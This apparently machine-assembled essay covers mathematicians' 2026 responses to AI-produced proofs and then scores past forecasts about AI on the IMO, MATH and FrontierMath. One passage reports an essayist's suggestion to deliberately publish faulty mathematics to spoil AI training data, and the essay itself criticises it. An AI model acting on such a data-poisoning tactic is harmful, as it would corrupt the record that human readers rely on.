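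Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that understanding matters but argues that its meaning keeps changing. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he follows this change from geometric constructions through symbolic calculation to computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which no individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians already use theorems they have not digested. Nguyen also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, a once difficult task that nobody minds satellite navigation having made trivial.

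But the engineers who run the satellites know how the system works, and a mathematician who cites a theorem without digesting it has usually been able to assume that somebody else has. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, nobody had digested it. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret such proofs together. This may well happen, but only if enough people want to do the work.

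András Juhász objects for a different reason, arguing in Proofs and Prompts that research exists to advance public knowledge rather than to give researchers a rewarding journey. He says the public would be appalled if cancer researchers refused a quick cure from AI because they valued the slow process of experiment. He concludes that either mathematical problems don't matter to the public, in which case it is hard to justify paying people to study them, or mathematicians should welcome the solutions.

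The comparison with medicine is only partly fair, because a drug helps patients who know nothing about how it works, while much of pure mathematics has no users except other mathematicians. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, an essay arguing that mathematicians should resist AI companies, tasmin adds that the public benefits mainly from having a community of people who teach and explain mathematics, and cares little about new theorems. Juhász could reply that abstract work often finds applications decades later, and he points to uses of topology and differential equations in cancer research. His argument is strongest for the case he describes, where the model produces a checkable proof that people can read. He is also arguing against people who want to keep AI away from certain problems, which the medallists did not ask for.

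### Have mathematicians treated solved problems as a proxy?

Litt (2026), a mathematician at the University of Toronto, uses a thought experiment in *A beginning for mathematics* to support the claim that theorems are only a proxy for the goal of mathematics. A computer could prove endless theorems by starting from the axioms and applying the rules of logic forever. It could even settle open problems by first conjecturing every possible statement in alphabetical order. Litt argues that nobody would call this a success, so the goal cannot simply be to prove theorems. He then imagines that the machine also chooses interesting questions and explains its answers beautifully. He thinks human mathematicians would still be needed, because people would not understand the machine's answers just by having them.

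Marcus Zibrowius, a mathematician in Düsseldorf, argues in *Disgusted by AI?* (2026) that the profession has in practice treated the proxy as the goal. Mathematicians get jobs and grants for being first to prove something, he says, but only compliments for explaining a known proof. He describes an eminent colleague who worked through the summer holidays to publish a construction that an AI model had found, for fear that anyone who asked the same question would get the same answer. He notes that even the Leiden values include the credit that authors take for their discoveries. In his view, AI companies have taken the existing culture to its extreme.

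His reading of the Leiden Declaration is selective, since it also lists understanding, clarity and judgement among the things mathematics produces. But his main charge is about how mathematicians behave, and his anecdotes fit what Harlev reported about students racing to post results. The charge does not refute the medallists. If the profession rewarded solved problems as a proxy for the understanding that usually came with them, it shares the blame for what happens when machines solve problems without providing understanding.

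Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply appeared beside Nguyen's, agrees with the medallists about understanding but finds it strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it. He thinks the twenty-five Fields medallists wasted a chance to press universities and journals to change what they reward. This is a fair criticism of the medallists' text, which says only that the profession will have to adapt. Tao's own proposals about what journals should require, and the association's working groups on hiring, teaching and journals, at least begin to address it.

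### Can too many answers do harm?

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), an essay from April, contains a small example of the damage the medallists fear. David Bessis, who left academic mathematics and founded a machine-learning company, announced what he considers his best theorem as a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that someone younger would write it up. He now thinks that claiming the result removed any incentive to do so. A lab that announces hundreds of results without good explanations may remove that incentive on a much larger scale.

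The medallists mention other ways AI could do harm. Famous problems act as landmarks, and supervisors choose problems that will develop their students' skills. If a supervisor gives a student a question meant to take two years and a model answers it in an afternoon, the student could still learn by working on it but could not publish the answer as new, and would probably switch to something else. tasmin expects similar effects among established researchers, who may stop sharing half-finished ideas because anyone with a language model could complete them first.

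Juhász is less worried. He argues that most solved problems lead to deeper questions, and that theft of ideas was common long before AI, so many mathematicians already hesitate to discuss unfinished work. The Jacobian counterexample supports his optimism, because people found the structure behind it within days. But the counterexample was short and famous, and whoever explained it could expect some credit. The harm is likely to be greater for long or obscure results. Many AI-generated proofs on the Erdős problems website remain unchecked because no expert has been willing to check them.

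Antieau (2026), in *Fast math/slow math*, proposes that two kinds of mathematics should coexist, modelled on fast food and the slow food movement. Slow mathematics would include spending months on one paper and helping a student to a first theorem. Fast mathematics would use every available tool, because engineers and scientists depend on the results, and mathematicians cannot expect to keep their place in society if they refuse to help with its largest problems. The comparison leaves out who would pay for slow mathematics. A slow restaurant can charge more for its food, but slow mathematicians compete with fast ones for the same posts, so departments would probably need to hire slow mathematicians deliberately.

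In August Litt (2026) had described how this might end in *The End of Mathematics*, which reproduces a talk given at a meeting at OpenAI. The organisers had asked for a future that everyone would like to avoid. In Litt's, AI becomes better than people at all mathematics, but human understanding stalls, and perhaps progress too, because institutions do not adapt. Litt presents this as a warning rather than a prediction. Nobody can yet measure whether understanding has declined, so the medallists were right to write only that mass production "could" do damage.

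### Are the labs the cause?

In The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University and one of the 16 Leiden authors, described "a competition to the death" in which labs use mathematics to attract investors. Labs do have this incentive, since famous theorems make good advertisements. Doğan replied "Well, of course" to the medallists' complaint about misaligned goals. He thought it naive to expect corporations to have anything but commercial aims.

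Litt argues that the underlying problem is the technology, whatever one thinks of the labs. Existing models can produce fairly good results for a few dollars, and they would still be able to even if the AI companies collapsed. A plan for mathematics should therefore not depend on labs losing interest, governments breaking them up or a financial bubble bursting.

The events of 2026 mostly support Litt. In January, amateurs were already solving Erdős problems with publicly available models, and no change in the labs' release policies would have stopped them. But the labs decide how many results they publish at once, how well they explain them and which unreleased models they test on open problems, so their incentives still affect the pace and quality of new results.

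Litt also advises against retreating to whatever machines cannot yet do. Universities could start to reward theory-building, exposition and good questions because models seem weaker there, but the models will probably improve faster than universities can change their criteria. Litt wants to keep the activities that mathematicians value for their own sake, such as learning seminars, chance conversations and students' unplanned visits to professors.

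### Mathematicians who refuse to use AI

In a statement published by the University of Edinburgh, Scholze writes that he thinks about his ideas without AI and tries to avoid reading AI-generated text. He compares mathematical ideas to children, who have to grow over years. He does not ask other mathematicians to make the same choice.

tasmin wants the whole profession to stop asking language models for new proofs, at least until mathematicians agree on rules, and gives three reasons. People understand mathematics best by creating it together, so handing over proofs will weaken the community that does the understanding. Companies trained their models on mathematicians' work and will use them to make mathematicians' jobs worse. And each important theorem proved with AI helps an industry that tasmin considers dangerous to everyone.

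In the essay, tasmin openly concedes that mathematics would progress more slowly without AI, that people would break a ban, and that a worldwide ban is unlikely. tasmin replies that an action can be morally wrong even if avoiding it is difficult or means giving something up. The claim that using AI helps the companies is convincing for a famous conjecture that a lab can advertise, but much less so for a routine lemma. One of the forms of resistance tasmin suggests, deliberately publishing faulty mathematics to spoil the training data, would also harm the human readers the essay is meant to protect.

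tasmin also proposed a yearly limit on the number of papers each person can release, an idea close to arXiv's later monthly limit.

### How Tao's view changed

Tao had for years encouraged mathematicians to experiment with AI, and Quanta Magazine called him the field's evangelist for it. In late May 2026 he appeared in an OpenAI video that promoted its products for research. Harris criticised this but called Tao "a very generous person". By 11 June Tao had endorsed the Leiden Declaration, so he already had concerns about companies' behaviour.

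Tao went further in September. On the 9th, the day after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, he wrote on his blog, with mixed feelings, about "that infamous advertisement". Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* reports that Tao thought the situation had become markedly worse and that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society. He signed the medallists' declaration two days later. The following week he supported the Royal Society letter but could not sign it because of his past work with the industry.

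His view of the companies changed much more than his view of the tools, which he still uses. But Doğan found it striking that a declaration against them came from people who had spent years encouraging colleagues to use the companies' products.

### What the declarations have changed

The declarations have had little visible effect on what labs release. On 11 September the medallists objected to the use of open problems as benchmarks, and 25 days later OpenAI published hundreds of new results. The association, which condemned that release, added about 200 members between 8 and 21 October. According to Actu Alt Plus, OpenAI is paying for a programme at the Simons Foundation, a major funder of mathematics.

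The Leiden Declaration's effect on how labs release results is easier to find, and it probably came through AGMAI. Ulrike Tillmann, who explained the International Mathematical Union's endorsement of the declaration, joined the group. Several of AGMAI's recommendations develop Leiden principles, such as crediting earlier work and disclosing how a result came about, and OpenAI partly followed some of these recommendations. The declaration had also insisted on publication in peer-reviewed venues. For proofs that nobody yet understands, AGMAI asked only for deposit in an independent repository. This was a sensible retreat, since journals could not have refereed hundreds of machine-written papers at once.

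The Leiden declaration's most concrete request to mathematicians was that every paper include a section on tools and computing. In a September count, De Bie found that most new papers still had no statement about AI, but without a count from before June, it is impossible to tell whether the declaration had made disclosure more common. The declarations do not bind any university or journal. In late October, Actu Alt Plus was still waiting for the association's working groups to propose rules on teaching, hiring and publishing.

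## Scoring the forecasts about competitions and benchmarks

Litt's advice to universities rests on a forecast about how fast models will improve. People have made forecasts about AI and mathematics for years, many with a probability and a deadline. Most of those about competitions and benchmarks were too low. They are the easiest to score, because a medal or a percentage is less open to dispute than whether a model is "doing research".

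### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it came true. The forecast "AI will soon be good at mathematics" has none. A prediction market, where people bet on an event and the price serves as a probability, must state them. One market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, required an AI to earn a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems within the contestants' time limits, and required reliable publications to report it within a month of the contest.

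The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 16% chance. If the penalty were the plain gap, forecasting 16% would give an average penalty of 0.27 and forecasting 0% only 0.16, so the forecaster would do better to exaggerate. With squared gaps, forecasting 0% still gives an average penalty of 0.16, but forecasting 16% gives 0.13, the lowest of any forecast.

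One outcome is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, since an event with a true chance of 2% still happens one time in 50. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, ranking forecasters by Brier score does not work when they have answered different questions.

### The MATH benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems that his research group had helped to create. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a share of $5,000 in prizes by predicting the record on 30 June of each of the next four years. The record was then 6.9%, and they predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and over 50% for June 2025. The 2025 forecast surprised Steinhardt because most people would score below 50%.

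*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the record on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%. Forecasters had expected roughly that level in 2025. The result came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on a large amount of mathematical text, which Google published on the day the forecasts resolved. A day earlier the record was still about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic.

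The forecasters also gave probabilities for a range of possible scores. If those probabilities are well calibrated, only one result in 20 should land above a forecast's 95th percentile. The June 2022 result, 50.3%, was far out in the tail. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range could be, which explains part of the miss. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record that Steinhardt paid about $2,500, worked without that limit and still placed 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

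People who worked on AI forecast no better. At least one told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do. Alexander Wei, then one of Steinhardt's doctoral students, forecast a score of 30% on MATH for July 2025 and thought everybody else was too optimistic. Wei recalled this when he announced OpenAI's IMO result that month, in a post reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

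Forecasts for the second year were much better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published a personal forecast for June 2023. The result, 69.6%, was at the forecast's 41st percentile, so the forecast was slightly too high (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The combined forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, was a little higher than Steinhardt's and did about as well overall.

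Some weeks after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3%, and readers of Steinhardt's post argued over whether such a score should count under the resolution criteria. Human contestants may not use calculators, and a program can solve some of the problems by trying a thousand possibilities. The only ban on such tools was in a comment under the Metaculus question.

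### A bet on Olympiad gold

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of AI, were arguing about how abruptly AI would advance, and looked for an event to which they would give different odds. They settled on the question of whether an AI built before one of the IMO contests from 2022 to 2025 could win gold in it (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, and Christiano later decided to treat these as 8% and 16%.

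In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put a similar question to 169 people, some of them experts in the tournament's subjects and others superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to gold-level performance by July 2025, which did occur. Shortly before that month's contest, the price on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market about Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet, was 45%.

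| Forecast | Made | Probability | Brier score | Score if no AI had won gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Christiano | 2021–2022 | 8% | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | 16% | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Market | July 2025 | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

All of these forecasts scored worse than a 50% forecast, which would have scored 0.25. The market had an unfair advantage because its traders had seen AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 come within a point of gold in 2024. Yudkowsky was closer than Christiano, but at 16% he still thought gold was unlikely.

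Another way to compare two forecasters is to divide the probabilities they gave to what happened. A ratio of two is called one bit of evidence. For example, a toss that lands heads is one bit of evidence that a coin has two heads rather than being fair, because a two-headed coin lands heads 100% of the time and a fair coin 50%. Yudkowsky gave the gold medals 16% and Christiano 8%, so the medals were one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Somebody who had trusted them equally should now consider Yudkowsky's view twice as likely as Christiano's, or 67% against 33%, if the two numbers fairly represent their views.

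Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have gained much less than Yudkowsky did. Christiano's forecast gave that outcome a 92% probability and Yudkowsky's gave it 84%, a ratio of 1.095, or about an eighth of a bit. This asymmetry is fair, because Christiano's forecast would have been only slightly better than Yudkowsky's.

Christiano agreed in advance to give Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit". He first suggested that observers might give Yudkowsky twice the weight in future, but moved the suggestion to a footnote after a reader called it far too strong. Each of them had thought about the question for a few hours at most, so the outcome tested their hasty intuitions more than their theories of AI. Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his views, including raising his probability of AI that transforms the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Few forecasters make such commitments,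 which make a miss harder to explain away.

He also gave 4% to the harder event of an AI solving the hardest problem at one of these contests. He normally counted Problem 6 as the hardest, but chose Problem 3 if it was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. That exception applied in 2024, so Problem 3 counted. AlphaProof solved Problem 6 but not Problem 3, and it also took too long. In 2025 neither OpenAI's model nor Google DeepMind's solved Problem 6. His 4% therefore scores 0.0016, although an AI had solved the problem that most people would call the hardest of 2024.

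### Did the 2025 result meet the wording?

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained on the market's page how he would judge the bet. The AI could write proofs in ordinary language or formally, but had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. It had to earn gold without counting partial credit. The company had to choose its system and settings beforehand, and could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. He would accept the company's own marking if it looked defensible.

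OpenAI's result fits these terms. Its model wrote five complete proofs, enough for gold, in two sessions of 4.5 hours. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that OpenAI announced the result right after the closing ceremony. Outsiders could not check whether anyone had adjusted the model after seeing the problems, but Christiano had promised to give any attempt within a week the benefit of the doubt. According to a comment under his original post, the market resolved to yes and he confirmed it.

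Yudkowsky had written of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano required an AI built before the contest and said he would have given Yudkowsky's looser version about a 10% chance. The medals satisfied both wordings because they came in July from models that already existed.

The July 2025 medals did not settle the best-known public question on the subject, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), because it requires an AI that anybody can download. Yudkowsky had rejected a similar requirement in the IMO Grand Challenge, the proposal behind the bet, as a "foolish little real-world obstacle". During the 2021 discussion, a participant gave the Metaculus median as 2039. By February 2025 it was April 2026, and in October 2025 the question was still open with an estimate of August 2026. Because of the open-source requirement, reading that estimate as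 the expected arrival of gold-level AI would give a date about a year too late.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved before. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold, and Christiano would have looked like the better forecaster. This does not justify the 2.3% forecast, because forecasters also have to allow for lucky sets of problems. Christiano did, estimating that a system with some predictable strengths, such as geometry and functional equations, would win gold in 10–20% of years.

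### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, whose problems have single answers that a program can mark, was meant to stay difficult for AI for longer. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and estimated that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so a level Todd had expected around 2030 arrived more than three years early. Most of the panel had been less optimistic than Todd.

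Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026, which makes the 94% harder to compare with Todd's forecast, because he forecast scores on the old problems. But the correction cannot explain why the forecast was too low, because the 40% was on the old problems and beat the forecast a year before the deadline. A later model reached 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 of the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

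Other forecasters did well on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that in a survey from around the start of 2025, the median forecast for the end of that year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. In July 2025 a small play-money market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, gave 2026 a 41% chance, the highest of any year. Adding the 16% for 2025 and the 0.2% for 2024 gives a 57% chance of reaching 80% by the end of 2026, which has a Brier score of 0.18.

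Oddly, the survey's respondents expected more from 2025 than Todd expected from 2026, even though Todd had several months' more information. This is probably because the forecasters used different starting points.

### Drawing the wrong line through the scores

Models scored under 2% on FrontierMath when Epoch launched the benchmark in late 2024, and GPT-5 scored about 25% in August 2025. But OpenAI had already reported about 24% for its o3 model by the start of 2025, so the apparent gain by August depended on which score was the starting point.

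A straight line through the launch score and GPT-5's score gives between 60% and 70% at the end of 2026. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. On such a curve, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as long as one from 10% to 20%. An S-curve through the same two scores gives more than 95% at the end of 2026, close to what happened. Todd's 32% makes more sense as a forecast from the period after o3, when scores were flat.

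Todd gives a similar explanation. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the fast trend and the old slow one. Todd also admits missing the point about the curve. After correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025, Todd made more accurate forecasts.

On 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, covering subjects from nuclear weapons to solar power, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Extrapolation itself was therefore not the problem, but forecasters who extend a trend have to decide where it starts and what shape it has, so two sensible people can get 32% and 95% from the same scores.

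### Hard problems and new methods

Many forecasters treated difficult problems as different in kind from easy ones. Christiano first thought AI winning gold at the IMO by 2025 was completely out of reach. He raised his estimate within days, without any news about AI, after looking at old problems and the scores needed for medals. Christiano, who had been to the IMO himself, later called this a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. Many IMO problems turned out to have methodical solutions that suit a computer.

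In 2022, a reader who had won an IMO silver medal and served on the jury of another international competition gave a higher estimate. The reader expected existing methods to solve the geometry problems, which were worth 14 points in a year with two of them. An AI would then need to solve the easiest combinatorics problem and one or two in algebra or number theory. The reader didn't expect computers to solve the hardest combinatorics problems soon, and in 2025 they did not. This forecast was better because the reader considered each type of problem separately instead of asking whether machines could match gifted teenagers.

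New methods caused the forecasters' biggest single miss. Minerva raised the record on the MATH benchmark by 43 points at once, partly by writing out its reasoning and taking the most common answer from many attempts. Superforecasters in the tournament initially overlooked this result, giving only a 5% chance to 2024 scores above 55% when the record was already 50.3%. The superforecasters gave the eventual outcome a 9.3% chance, and the tournament's experts gave it 21.4%.

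Steinhardt tried to allow for such methods in the 2022 forecast by listing possible improvements and guessing what each would add. Most of them happened. But Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models usually also learn from more data, and that a new model can be better in some ways and worse in another, and concluded that forecasters should leave room for "other" causes. One reader of the first review suggested using past cases to estimate how much room to leave. On Lambada, a language benchmark, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. When models do badly on a new benchmark, often nobody has yet tried hard to solve it.

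People working at labs made these mistakes too. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalls a colleague asking in Wei's first week at OpenAI when a model would win IMO gold. Wei thought 2025 was "really unlikely".

### Forecasts that were too early

Some forecasts overestimated AI progress. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, forecasters predicted a score of 70.4% by June 2022 on a benchmark for recognising images altered to fool the computer, but the actual result was lower. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that records prominent public predictions, had settled five by September 2026. Only the prediction of IMO gold by 2025 came true. The four misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and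 that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't represent forecasts in general. Forecasters mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests with clear marking, while the site's failed predictions were mostly about AI's effect on jobs or its performance across every human ability. A model that can answer exam questions may still be far from replacing the people who take the exam. Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders' predictions is that what they expected within six months happened in six to 18 months.

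Caution was also right in some other fields. Tournament participants expected green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters did much worse than experts on AI, but their scepticism was right often enough elsewhere that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions.

Overconfidence makes errors in either direction worse. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027. One question asked what share of entrants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025) found in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* that the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them. Readers could have given a range as wide as 0 to 100%, but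 few did.

The low forecasts about MATH, the IMO and FrontierMath also share a cause, since the same language models and the same ways of training them to reason improved all three results. The three misses are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting bias than three independent misses would be, and raising every new estimate to compensate could overshoot. Steinhardt's forecast for 2023, made a few weeks after Minerva's surprising results, was slightly too high.

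## Predicting when AI would do research mathematics

Whether AI is "doing research mathematics" is harder to judge than whether a model won a medal, because the phrase can mean solving a problem that someone else has stated, proving a famous conjecture, asking a good question, building a theory or explaining a result. Few forecasters said which they meant. The table lists some of their forecasts by date, with the status of each in early December 2026.

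| Made | Forecaster | Claim | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Bill Gasarch, computer scientist | A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture will come by 2011 | Wrong |
| 2016 | Gasarch | It will come by 2026 | Right |
| 2022 | Lance Fortnow, computer scientist | AI that fills in and checks the proofs in a research paper is a long way off | Wrong |
| 2023 | Terence Tao | The AI of 2026, properly used, will be a trustworthy co-author | Right about its usefulness, less so about trust |
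| January 2025 | Fortnow | AI will check well-written proofs with Lean in the "near future" | Right |
| March 2025 | Daniel Litt | AI probably won't write a top-journal paper on its own by 2030 | Litt conceded in August 2026 |
| January 2026 | Gasarch | The Unique Games proof is 10 to 20 years away | It came that autumn |
| May 2026 | Thomas Bloom | Other areas will see successes like the unit distance result in the coming months and years | Right within months |
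| May 2026 | Thang Luong | Hopes that AI and mathematicians will jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030 | Open |
| For the end of 2026 | Chenyang An | AI will be better than the median mathematician at finding and at checking proofs | Probably right about finding, untested on checking |

### Early forecasts

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, unless P = NP, a standard method already gets as close to the best answer as any fast algorithm can for many optimisation problems. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, lists 20 years of his own forecasts about the conjecture. In January 2026 he expected a proof by 2046. This was literally right, as he points out, but he had been thinking of 10 to 20 years, and OpenAI's manuscript is dated 23 September. A single deadline hides this sort of error. If he had given a probability for each year, most of the probability would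 have fallen after 2035, and the error would have been obvious.

In a 2022 article, Fortnow dreamed of giving an AI one of his papers and having it fill in the details and verify the proof. By January 2025, after a mathematics conference in Seattle, he expected systems that could do the verifying soon, and noted that mathematicians were really frightened of what would come next (Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025)). In November 2026 he admitted that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years (Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026)). He had expected AI to check proofs well before it could discover them, but the two abilities arrived almost together.

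Tao was bolder, expecting in 2023 that AI of 2026, "when used properly, will be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research", as quoted by the blog AI Beat (2026). At some point before 2026, traders on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, gave a 25% chance that AI would do a co-author's share of a real paper by the end of 2025. In September 2024 Tao compared working with an OpenAI model to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. By March 2026 he was regularly using ChatGPT to write code and make images for his research, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), which also promotes the product.

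The least accurate part of Tao's forecast was the word "trustworthy". Referees in the First Proof tests found misquoted theorems and a citation of a result that did not exist. In 2026 a mathematician still had to check a model's proof, preferably in Lean, before relying on it, whereas a colleague's proof might be taken on trust. Otherwise the forecast was too modest, because by the autumn some mathematicians were crediting models with the main ideas of their papers.

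Harris (2025), in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, reports on a talk about superhuman AI mathematicians that the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora gave at a forum in Heidelberg.

By May 2026 the mood among mathematicians had also shifted. Bloom made his forecast in the companion paper to the unit distance result, and on 10 July the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge considered it fulfilled. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told *Nature* that a year earlier people had thought language models might never get beyond their training data (Castelvecchi 2026). Luong, who leads a Google DeepMind team, expressed his hope about the Fields Medal in the same article. Only one more set of medals is due by 2030, at that year's congress.

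### Litt's bet against autonomous research

In March 2025 Litt bet against Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, gives the terms:

- By March 2030, the best AI models must be able to write papers in number theory as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025.
- The AI must work on its own, with no detailed mathematical guidance.
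- It may spend up to $100,000 per paper on inference, the computing needed to run a trained model.
- Litt decides whether the papers are good enough.

Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. At these odds Litt would profit on average only if the AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding, so he must have put its chance below that. At one point traders in Besiroglu's Manifold market on the bet put the AI's chance at 63%.

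In July 2025, after the IMO gold medals, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." He pointed out that IMO contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years (quoted in Willison 2025). He thought models might still lack long-term planning, consistency, clear rewards to train on and enough training data, though he added that labs might solve some of these obstacles soon. He was commenting on what the medals showed, not predicting a date. The proof appeared 16 months later. His remark was reasonable on the evidence, but it would have been badly wrong as a forecast that the proof was far off.

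Daniel Litt changed his mind in stages. In a conversation with Epoch AI after the medals, he rated the open problems that AI had solved as about as hard as an easy or middling IMO problem. In February 2026 he announced, "I now expect to lose this bet" (Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026)). In First Proof's experimental round that month, OpenAI's model appeared to solve five of the ten problems and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Litt told reporters that the results were better than he had expected (Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*).

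Litt conceded in early August, a few days after OpenAI announced its ten Astra results. No AI had yet met the terms, but he expected one to very soon. He told Be Giant that he had misjudged both the speed and the shape of progress. He had assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' best work covered only a "fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. They still lacked many human skills, though their enormous knowledge made up for some of these.

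Two months later OpenAI released the "quasi-Riemann" theorem, the number theory result that Kontorovich thought would have won a human a Fields Medal. If it came from a single prompt and a typical amount of computing, as most of that release did, the AI worked alone and used at most about 1% of the allowed budget. The mathematics would clearly have been good enough, but the writing might not have been, and Litt would have had to decide how much that mattered. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself would not count, because Alpöge guided Claude and there was no paper.

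### Which parts of research has AI done?

AI is closest to meeting forecasts about solving problems that someone else has stated, though forecasters set very different standards even for this. In *Forward looking*, An compares AI with the median professional mathematician on proofs in ordinary language, excluding Lean. ProofCouncil's score of nine out of ten in October supports An's forecast about finding proofs, since a typical mathematician would probably struggle with most of ten problems from other people's specialities. No comparable test exists for checking proofs. Readers using AI models found problems in Masullo's draft within hours, but nobody measured how many real errors they missed or how many false alarms they raised.

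The essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* sets a much higher standard. Its "vastly superhuman" AI would answer a problem with a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours if a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in about ten years. OpenAI's October model fully solved about 6% of 4,000 open problems with about three hours of computing each. The model would meet the standard only if people could not have solved most of the others in ten years, which seems unlikely. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis also took far longer than a couple of hours.

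A dozen traders on Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems* bet on whether a public AI will be more likely than a person working without AI to solve a typical open conjecture in the same amount of time. At one point they gave this an 18% chance by the end of 2030. The answer depends heavily on the time allowed. AI is probably already ahead when each side gets an afternoon per problem, but specialists could still win on many problems if both had a decade. Even so, the autumn's results suggest that 18% is too low.

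AI has clearly met the harder-sounding standard of proving a famous conjecture. Manifold traders once gave a 1% chance that a model would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2025. The forecast earned an excellent Brier score, but the proof came less than 11 months after the deadline, so a low probability for one year was very weak evidence about the next.

There is much less evidence that AI can ask good questions or build theories. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in autumn 2026 that there was very little evidence that AI could "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". At one point traders on Manifold gave a 32% chance that people would widely recognise AIs as having developed a new foundational theory before 2030. Even if an AI proposed such a theory in 2028, people might not widely recognise it by 2030. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode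 *Terence Tao*, people can take decades or more to confirm a correct idea, and Copernicus's theory of the solar system at first made worse predictions than the one it replaced.

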